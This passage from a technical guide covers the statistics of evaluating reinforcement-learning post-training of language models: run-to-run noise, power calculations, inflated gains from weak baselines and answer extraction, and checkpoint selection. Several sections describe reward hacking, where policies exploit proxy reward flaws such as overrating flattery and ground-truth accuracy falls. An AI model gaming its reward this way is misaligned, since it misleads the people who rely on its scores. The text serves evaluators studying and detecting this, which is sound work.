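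| Runs | Standard error over runs | Full standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.025 |

With 100 runs, the usual error bar is about eight times too small for a claim about new prompts. Three runs scored on 5,000 prompts, with one sample per prompt, would have a full standard error of 0.022. This is smaller than the full standard error for 100 runs on 500 prompts, and it takes the same number of scored outputs per run.

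To estimate the full standard error, an evaluator can average each prompt's gain over the runs and calculate the standard error across prompts, then take the square root of the sum of its square and the square of the standard error over runs. In the three-run example, 0.025 and 0.018 combine to 0.031. This method slightly overestimates the standard error because it counts a little of the noise twice.

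### The power calculation

Suppose that two methods start from the same initial policy and have a true difference in gain of $d$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured gain between runs of one method. With $R$ runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. As in the calculation for prompts, $d$ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

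$$R\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, applies this formula with a run standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The middle column below gives Verma's results. The last column gives the number of runs needed to measure one method's gain over its initial policy. This is half as many, because the initial policy is the same every time, so only one average contains run noise.

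| True difference or gain | Runs of each method, to compare two | Runs to measure one method's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 |
| 3 points | 44 | 22 |
| 2 points | 99 | 50 |

The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. Allowing for error in estimating $\sigma$ raises the run counts in the first row to 17 and 10, and makes little difference to the other rows.

Verma concludes from this calculation that one or three seeds are too few to establish most of the small gains reported from them. That is true if the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, but the chapter does not name the model or task behind that figure. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about six runs of each method would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

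The calculation needs the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the error from a limited number of test questions. Averaging several late checkpoints smooths out fluctuations within a run, but if the whole run scored low by chance, the average will be low too.

The measured standard deviation also includes sampling noise, which takes much less compute to reduce than run noise. If a policy has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems and answers each one once, sampling alone gives its score a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who finds a large spread between runs should therefore score more outputs from the existing models before training new ones. Subtracting the sampling variance $s_T^2/(nk)$ from the variance between runs isolates the rest of the variation.

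The larger numbers of runs in the table are impractical for most experiments. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write code, and one run took about 44 hours on 256 graphics processors, or about 11,000 processor-hours. Making 99 runs of each of two methods at that scale would take about 2.2 million processor-hours.

### Why run noise differs between studies

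| Study | Training | What the seed changed | Score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 5 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning of an adapter, 3 runs | Adapter's starting values, data order | Average over three kinds of Greek question, most likely answer only | 4.4 points |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on all weights, 3 runs of each method | Data order, sampled outputs | Average over 14 benchmarks, 8 answers per question | 0.32 and 0.34 points |

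The three runs in the Greek study scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. The second run did badly mainly on logic, where it scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the overall score is a plain average of its three parts, logic accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point gap between the first two runs.

The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score is the average accuracy across the three classes. According to the study, the logic score swings because of changes in how readily a model answers "unknown". In one case, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while accuracy on the other two classes barely moved. That drop alone lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall average by about 7. Much of the apparent instability could therefore come from how readily the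 model answers "unknown", which the benchmark weights heavily.

The score used by Xiao and colleagues averages 14 benchmarks, so it is much less sensitive to any single habit. If the fluctuations on those benchmarks were independent, averaging would divide their standard deviation by about 3.7. Sampling eight answers per question probably helps too, because a small change in the model's probabilities would shift an average over samples only slightly. The same change can flip the answer when a model always gives its most likely one.

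The training also differed. The Greek study used supervised learning, a randomly initialised adapter, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its developers leave open whether that routing increases the variation between runs. None of these experiments changed one factor at a time, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very imprecise. The Greek study's estimate of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The same calculation for a standard deviation of 0.32 gives roughly 0.17 to 2.0. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the studies is probably real, but neither figure is reliable enough for planning. The Greek study's calculation, which uses 4.4, gives about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points. Replacing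 4.4 with the ends of its interval gives 3 runs and about 400.

Run noise also depends on what the evaluator measures. The three Greek runs whose accuracy varied so much all reasoned in Greek when asked to, and their typical reasoning lengths were similar, at 132, 148 and 152 words. Three runs might be plenty to show that training changed the language of a model's reasoning but far too few to show a small change in its accuracy. An evaluator should estimate run noise from runs that use their own recipe and score, and use a figure from another paper only as a rough guess.

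### Working through three runs

Xiao and colleagues compared their method, VEP-RL, with DAPO. Both trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images.

| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

The mean difference is 3.15 points and the standard deviation of the three differences is 0.61, so the standard error is $0.61/\sqrt3=0.35$. With only three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore 3.15 ± 1.50, or 1.64 to 4.65.

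This is good evidence that VEP-RL beats DAPO on these 14 benchmarks with this model, though the size of the advantage is uncertain by a factor of almost three. The interval does not apply to other benchmarks. For two other models, Xiao and colleagues report advantages of 2.44 and 1.93 points over the strongest competing method, but they did not repeat the comparison across seeds. Those results would also be convincing if run noise were as small for those models, which the experiments did not test.

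Three runs give such wide intervals partly because the average is noisy, but mostly because they provide a poor estimate of how noisy it is. The three values could be close together by luck, and the large multiplier allows for that possibility. The penalty falls quickly as runs are added:

| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
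| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval's width, and halving it again takes more than ten runs. Five is a sensible minimum when the budget allows. Many papers, including the two Princeton studies, report the three-run mean plus or minus one standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve, that range contains the recipe's true mean only about 77% of the time. The mean plus or minus one standard error contains it about 58% of the time.

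### Pairing runs by seed

The interval above pairs the two methods' runs by seed. Pairing helps if the same seeds tend to be lucky for both methods, because subtraction then removes the shared luck. Here pairing increased the spread instead. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.61, whereas independent runs with the methods' own standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.34 would give about 0.47. DAPO's best seed was VEP-RL's worst, but three pairs are too few to show that this was more than chance.

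There was little reason to expect a DAPO run and a VEP-RL run with the same seed to score high or low together. The seed puts the prompts in the same order, but the two policies soon have different weights and produce different outputs. DAPO's dynamic sampling also replaces some of the prompts, so its batches soon differ from VEP-RL's.

Treating the runs as two independent groups gives an interval of 2.40 to 3.89 points, half as wide as the paired one. It is narrower partly because all six scores contribute to the estimate of run noise, which lowers the multiplier from 4.30 to 2.78. With three runs per method, pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.6. With ten runs per method, the threshold is about 0.15.

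An evaluator should choose between the seed-paired and unpaired analyses before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards understates the uncertainty. The unpaired analysis is the better default unless earlier runs show a strong correlation between seeds. Pairing by prompt is a separate choice and is still useful.

### Getting more from a limited number of runs

Reducing the run noise can be more efficient than adding runs. Verma found that training with weights stored at 4-bit precision gave a standard deviation about three times smaller than training at the usual 16-bit precision. Since the required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, it fell from 56 to about 7. This helps only if the low-precision recipe is the one being studied, because its average gain may also differ.

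Runs of different recipes can also be pooled to test the effect of one choice. The developers of the Greek models made 15 training runs, and compared the accuracy of those that included an extra phase of training with the accuracy of those that did not. The two groups differed by 6.9 points. When the developers randomly shuffled the labels showing which runs had the extra phase, a difference that large was very rare (p = 0.0008). A single pair of runs could not have established this effect, because two runs of the same recipe had differed by more than 6.9 points.

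Training at a series of settings gives similar evidence. Zheng and colleagues trained separate policies with six versions of a reward for code, each requiring programs to handle larger inputs than the last. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs running out of time or memory but more giving wrong answers. If the reward had no effect, six runs would fall in a predicted order by chance once in 720 times. Zheng and colleagues also repeated training with other seeds and found the same trade-off with both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Such a pattern is good evidence for the direction of an effect, but measuring the difference between two neighbouring settings still requires repeated runs.

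Reporting only the best of several runs is misleading. If the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, the best of three runs is on average 4.2 points above the recipe's mean, and the best of ten is 7.7 points above. A developer can reasonably release the best model, but its gain, even on test prompts, applies only to that model and overstates what another run of the recipe would achieve.

### When runs split into successes and failures

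The calculations so far assume that runs cluster around their average. But in the formatting experiment by Shang and colleagues, models trained with all-or-nothing reward learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Suppose that a successful run raises the share of correct outputs from 1% to 95% and a failed run leaves it at 1%. With five successes and five failures, the mean gain is 47 points, although each run gains either 94 points or none.

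The split probably comes from luck early in training. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 outputs each, and a prompt whose outputs all failed contributed nothing to the update. If the initial policy satisfied both constraints once in 10,000 outputs, only about one step in seven would contain a success. Once a few successes have changed the weights, further successes become more likely, so a run that gets them early can reach a higher reward than the others. Shang and colleagues likewise attribute the outcome to how often the policy sampled fully correct outputs during training, and found the results more consistent when the initial success rate was not low. Runs may therefore split when the success rate before training is very low.

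Failed runs can score as well as successful ones on proxy reward, or even higher. In the 2024 experiments by Huang and colleagues, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model reached higher training reward than the rest, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of those summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Choosing the run with the highest training reward would therefore have meant choosing a broken model. Because the paper reported these failures, readers can see that the recipe was unreliable at that size.

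Before reinforcement learning was used to train chatbots, researchers who applied it to games and simulated robots had found that results could change greatly with the seed. Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), and Agarwal and colleagues proposed better statistics for small numbers of runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021).

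When some runs succeed and others fail, the most useful report gives the result of every run, the number that succeeded, and the average gain among the successes. The evaluator should define success before looking at the results, for example as satisfying both constraints in at least half of the outputs. The mean over all runs is still the expected gain from a single run, but the report should give the success rate beside it. A developer who can make three runs and recognise a good one would care more about the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 87.5% if each run has a 50% chance of success.

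Measuring a success rate takes many runs. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, and three successes in three runs give 44% to 100%. If half of all runs fail, three runs will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, and the split will go unnoticed. Showing that a new method raises the success rate from 50% to 80% takes about 39 runs of each method.

A single bad run among three is especially hard to interpret. The developers of the Greek models suggest that their low-scoring run may reflect an occasional failure instead of ordinary variation, at a rate of roughly one run in three, but the interval for that rate is 6% to 79%. The evaluator should keep the bad run in the results unless they find a fault, such as a hardware crash, that would also have disqualified a good run. Otherwise, dropping it would make the recipe look better and more reliable than the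 evidence supports.

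## Choosing the starting model and the checkpoint

A gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in either score changes the gain by the same amount. If an evaluator scores the initial policy 15 points too low, the measured gain will be 15 points too high. More prompts, samples or training runs make the estimate more precise but do not remove this error. The choice of checkpoint needs as much care, because ground-truth reward can peak partway through a run, and the ranking of two methods can depend on when the evaluator compares them.

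### Baselines that are too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) pointed out the first problem in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was well below the scores other sources had published for the same model. In several, even the trained model scored below those published figures.

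One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, the source of the random-reward result on MATH-500. Baobao Algorithm Notes lists the other six in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* Of those six, one trains on a single example, and the rest replace the usual check of the final answer with signals such as the model's confidence or agreement among its answers.

*Spurious Rewards* reports an accuracy of 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other papers report 64.8% and 63.6%. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The table uses the reported accuracy after training and changes only the baseline.

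| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Implied accuracy after training | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer to one example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

The last column probably understates the gains. As a reader objected in the comments, a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained models' scores as well, which would leave the gains as reported. Chandak and colleagues had compared published figures without rerunning any models. They agreed that rerunning everything would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had released no trained models. Their main point was that a gain is poor evidence of better reasoning if changing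 the evaluation settings can produce it. The essay doesn't settle the size of the gains, which would lie between the second column and the last if better settings help the trained model less than the initial one.

Low baselines are common elsewhere too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve differential equations faster than conventional methods. Sixty of the papers understated how well the conventional methods perform.

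Surprising gains can also have explanations other than a weak baseline. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects the conflicting results to how well the starting model already suits the task.

### Why a starting model scores too low

Many of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in following instructions. The wording around a question strongly affects such a model's output. Reinforcement learning then uses one fixed prompt template, and the policy adapts to it. If the evaluator uses the training template for both models, the trained one has an advantage unrelated to mathematical ability. In a pilot in *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), one prompt left 45% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs without a readable answer.

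Answer extraction is another cause. A program has to find the model's answer in its text before a checker can compare it with the stored one, and many such programs search only for the LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer. A model that ends with "The correct answer is B" gets no credit, even if B is right.

Sampling temperature can also lower the baseline. A base model usually spreads its probability over more outputs than a policy does after reinforcement learning, so a high temperature tends to reduce the base model's accuracy more. A very low temperature can instead make a model repeat itself.

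An output that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. When Lyu tested the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a limit of 2,048 tokens, almost every output ran to the limit. A policy that had learned to stop after its answer would show a large gain with that limit, even if it solved no new problems.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds two causes. Some evaluations give the trained model a larger budget than the baseline. Training can also turn abstentions into confident answers. If the initial policy leaves 20% of four-option questions unanswered and the trained policy guesses at random on those, accuracy rises by 5 points even though the policy has learned nothing about the questions.

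### How much of a gain is answer format

Lyu measured the effect of answer extraction on released models, without any new training. The study took seven pairs of a base model and the model that reinforcement learning had produced from it, mostly for mathematics, and gave both members of each pair the same questions. It then scored the stored outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the gain according to the fixed one, then

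$$\text{format gain}=g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics the models were trained on. Four of the model pairs, all with about 7 billion parameters, showed a clear gain that the fixed extractor could measure. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The share of the gain attributed to format was therefore 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%).

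The cause was a change in where the models wrote their answers. Across all comparable pairs, 27% of the base models' outputs with a readable answer contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. On free-form mathematics, both boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read only the box.

For one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor, the gain on 500 ARC-Challenge questions depended almost entirely on the extractor:

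| Extractor | Where it searches for the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box only | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or clearly stated answer | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is too high, because the fixed extractor missed base-model answers here that the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found. As a check, Lyu had two language models each read 2,720 responses without being shown which model wrote them, and a third model settled disagreements. These readings gave a format share of 77%, which ranged from 75% to 87% under different rules for which comparisons to include.

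The 82% figure does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. The format share was only 2% (interval −19% to 20%) for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. The 82% figure is also not an estimate for published gains, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks for which their developers do not use them. But the same error could easily affect published results. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 results on out-of-domain multiple choice, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from text.

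A format gain can still be useful. If other software will read the model's answers from a box, a model that reliably uses one is better for that purpose. But the gain should not count as evidence that training added knowledge.

### A procedure for a fair baseline

1. Score the initial policy afresh, with the same prompts, software and number of attempts as the trained policy.
2. Use validation prompts to find good settings for the initial policy, including the prompt wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the temperature and the output limit. Then do the same for the trained policy.
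3. Compare the baseline with published scores for the same model. Explain any gap of more than a few standard errors before training begins.
4. For both models, report how often the extractor finds an answer and how often an output reaches the limit. Read some of the initial policy's failures by hand.
5. Store every output and score it again with a second extractor.

The second step gives two ways to calculate the gain, and both results are worth reporting. Suppose the initial policy scores 50% with the settings used in training and 62% with its best settings, while the trained policy scores 70% and 71%. The gain at the training settings is 20 points, which measures how much the new weights help when everything else stays the same. The gain between the best settings is 9 points, which measures what training added beyond a better prompt. Only the second gain supports the claim that the model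 can now do something it could not do before.

The fifth step separates the format gain from the gain in answers. In the ARC-Challenge example, a report could split the total gain of 30.6 points into 9.8 from answers and 20.8 from format. The standard error of the format gain is computed from the question-by-question differences between the two extractors, as for any other paired gain. If 104 of the 500 questions add to the format gain and none subtract from it, the standard error is 1.8 points.

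### Ground-truth reward during training

Even with an accurate baseline, the evaluator has to decide which checkpoint to score. Early in training, outputs with higher proxy reward are usually better. A policy that writes cover letters may learn to stop rambling and to mention the job, which raises both the proxy reward and the ground-truth reward. After these easy improvements, the remaining ways to raise the proxy reward may depend on the proxy's mistakes, such as scoring flattery too highly. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the ground-truth reward falls.

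Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause a fall. Gao and colleagues worked through the case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent error $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Selecting outputs whose proxy reward is higher by one unit then raises their expected gold reward by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and never declines. But it did decline in their experiments, so the proxy's errors must have followed some other pattern, such as growing larger on the unusual outputs that training favours.

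In 2022 they fitted the following curve to the gold reward of policies trained with PPO:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, $R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The curve returns to zero at $e\,d^*$, so the whole gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 2,700, if the curve still holds that far out. It does fail near the start of training, where it has an infinite slope.

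Later work supports parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted its win rates about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide a theoretical reason for the initial rise. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain satisfies

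$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons available for training the proxy, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The gain can grow with the square root of the KL divergence only until the comparison data run out. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

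Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They optimised by picking the best of many outputs or reweighting a fixed pool of outputs, and left policy training to future work.

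In policy-training experiments, the KL divergence at which overoptimisation starts can vary greatly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with a bonus for varied outputs instead of the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values similar to those the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without collapsing immediately.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which applied GRPO to legal reasoning, accuracy was already falling after a few dozen of the 476 steps:

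| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

With 84 questions, the fall from 0.500 to 0.333 is only about two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The final comparison, on 320 questions, leaves no doubt that the score fell, because training turned 141 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. The outputs also gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. KL values from different papers may not be comparable, because some software sums the divergence over all the tokens in an output and some averages it. A small KL divergence also does not rule out reward hacking.

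An evaluator should score ground-truth reward at several checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a warning sign that doesn't require a gold model. The experimenters split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

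### Comparing at equal steps, compute or KL divergence

The best time to stop also differs between proxies. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment of Razin and colleagues, where ArmoRM served as the ground truth, training on some proxies at first raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. The likely reason is reward variance, which was 0.630 for the proxy with the highest variance and 0.256 for ArmoRM. The early lead lasted "the first couple of epochs", or about one pass through the prompts, since the software counts two epochs per pass. An evaluator who stopped then would have ranked a proxy above the ground truth. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under ArmoRM, and it could decline through reward hacking.

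Razin and colleagues also plotted the same runs against KL divergence, which changed the order of the proxies. One proxy ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores. Training with it was among the slowest when measured in steps, but at a given level of ground-truth reward, its policy had moved much less from the initial policy than policies trained with less accurate proxies.

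The ranking can change, as in this invented example. Method A learns faster per step, but each step takes 2 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) instead of 1, and it moves the policy further.

| Steps | A: gain | A: GPU-hours | A: KL | B: gain | B: GPU-hours | B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 200 | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 400 | 4 | 0.10 | 200 | 1 |
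| 400 | 0.20 | 800 | 16 | 0.16 | 400 | 4 |
| 800 | 0.18 | 1,600 | 64 | 0.21 | 800 | 16 |

A leads 0.20 to 0.16 at 400 steps, but B leads 0.16 to 0.14 at 400 GPU-hours. B also leads at every KL value that both methods reach, and after 800 steps it leads on all three measures.

Comparing runs at equal steps is reasonable when only the reward differs and every step uses the same number of outputs. It is misleading when one method uses larger batches, produces longer outputs or, like DAPO, generates many outputs that it then discards. Comparing at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget, but the result then also depends on how efficient the software is.

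Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the starting model helps separate the direction in which a reward pushes the policy from how fast it pushes. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than picking the best of many outputs, yet the relation between proxy and gold reward was similar for both. A policy can also change in ways that raise KL divergence but affect neither reward.

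Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve gold reward at a given KL divergence. In their runs the penalty worked like early stopping, although they suspected that this depended on the training settings. According to the textbook, however, a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but may require more steps to reach that divergence. An evaluator who varies the penalty should therefore plot gold reward against both steps and KL divergence.

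### Fitting the whole curve

A comparison at one point can miss a later crossing, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve to the whole run. They trained models mainly on mathematics and held out 1,000 prompts. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers per held-out prompt, then fitted

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

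Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run reaches half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steeply accuracy rises. With $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$ and $B=2$, a run reaches 80% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 94% after 8,000.

Small batches did better early in training, but large batches overtook them and reached a higher ceiling. Raising the output limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens also slowed early progress but improved the final result. In both cases, someone comparing only short runs would have chosen the wrong setting.

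Three independent runs of one recipe gave a margin of about ±0.02 for $A$, so a difference of 0.01 between two recipes would mean little. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, well outside that margin.

Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because including them made the fits less stable. For most of the longer experiments, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 8,000. Their largest run matched a prediction made at 50,000 GPU-hours up to 100,000.

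The ceiling is harder to establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one in which accuracy rises by the same amount whenever compute doubles. Both had an average $R^2$ above 0.99, even though the simpler curve has no ceiling. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Unless accuracy has visibly begun to level off, reporting the predicted gain at up to twice the fitted compute is safer than reporting $A$.

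Khatri and colleagues use a curve that cannot fall. It suits accuracy measured with a reliable checker, but not a run in which the policy exploits its proxy reward. Fitted to the proxy reward in such a run, the curve would predict steady progress while the ground-truth reward declined.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Reporting the highest score among many checkpoints creates the same upward bias as picking the best of 20 equally good learning rates. If $n$ checkpoints have the same true gain and their measured gains have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard error $s$, the highest measured gain exceeds the true one by an average of

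$$s\,a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For $s=0.02$:

| Checkpoints | $a_n$ | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.045 |

Saving more checkpoints can therefore make a method look better. If two methods are equally good and the evaluator picks the best of 50 checkpoints for one and the best of 5 for the other, the first will appear 0.022 better on average.

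Evaluators normally score every checkpoint on the same prompts, which reduces the bias. An unusually favourable set of prompts raises all the scores together and does not influence which one comes out highest. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the average overstatement is

$$s\,a_n\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.75$, the overstatement for 20 checkpoints falls from 0.037 to 0.019. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower the reported gain as to raise it. The overstatement also shrinks when one checkpoint is truly much better than the rest, because that checkpoint would be selected even without a lucky error.

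Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set removes the bias, because the luck that raised its score on the validation prompts does not carry over to the test prompts. Drawing fresh outputs for the validation prompts would remove only the bias from sampling noise, because the checkpoint might still suit those prompts unusually well.

If the evaluator uses gold reward to stop each run at its peak, the result is the gain available to someone who can measure the ground truth during training, even if the chosen checkpoint is scored on the test set. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would probably stop later and gain less. To estimate what this developer would gain, the evaluator should fix the stopping point in advance or choose it by the proxy reward alone, and use the gold reward only to score the result.

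## Reading the training and held-out gains together

The gap is the gain on training prompts minus the gain on held-out prompts. If the gap is near zero, the change in ground-truth reward carries over to new prompts from the same source, whether training made the policy better or worse. If it is large, part of the change is specific to the training prompts. The gaps measured after two passes over the training data are small, and in one study the held-out gain remained after 25 repetitions of the same data. A small gap does not mean the gain is useful, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the scoring can usually do so on new prompts too.

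### Gains instead of final scores

In the earlier notation the gap is $G_S-G_{\mathcal D}$. Some papers instead subtract the final held-out score from the final training score. Let $V_S$ and $V_H$ be the average ground-truth reward on the training and held-out prompts. Then

$$V_S^{\text{after}}-V_H^{\text{after}}=\text{gap}+\bigl(V_S^{\text{before}}-V_H^{\text{before}}\bigr).$$

The bracket is how much easier the training prompts were for the initial policy, before any update. It can create the appearance of overfitting or hide the real thing, as in these two invented cases:

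| Held-out set | Training prompts | Held-out prompts | Difference in final scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than the training set | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.42 → 0.54 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Easier than the training set | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |

A random split makes the two sets equally hard on average, but any particular split will be a little uneven. Subtracting the "before" scores removes much of that unevenness. With the illustrative values used earlier (500 prompts in each set and 10 outputs per prompt), the standard error is 0.047 for the difference in final scores and 0.037 for the gap between the gains.

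Subtracting the held-out gain from the training gain does not correct for unequal room to improve. If the initial policy already solves 90% of the held-out problems and 50% of the training problems, the held-out gain cannot exceed 10 points, and the training gain will probably be larger even if the model memorised nothing. An evaluator should therefore report both sets' average scores before and after training, and treat a large difference between the two "before" scores as a sign that the split was not random.

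### The standard error of the gap

The training and held-out sets contain different prompts, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_S^2+\text{SE}_H^2}.$$

Each term is the standard error over prompts for that set, and the smaller set contributes most of the gap's standard error. Suppose an evaluator scores 8,000 training prompts and 300 held-out prompts, again with 10 outputs each. The standard errors are 0.007 for the training set and 0.034 for the held-out set. The gap's standard error is 0.035, and scoring more training prompts would barely reduce it.

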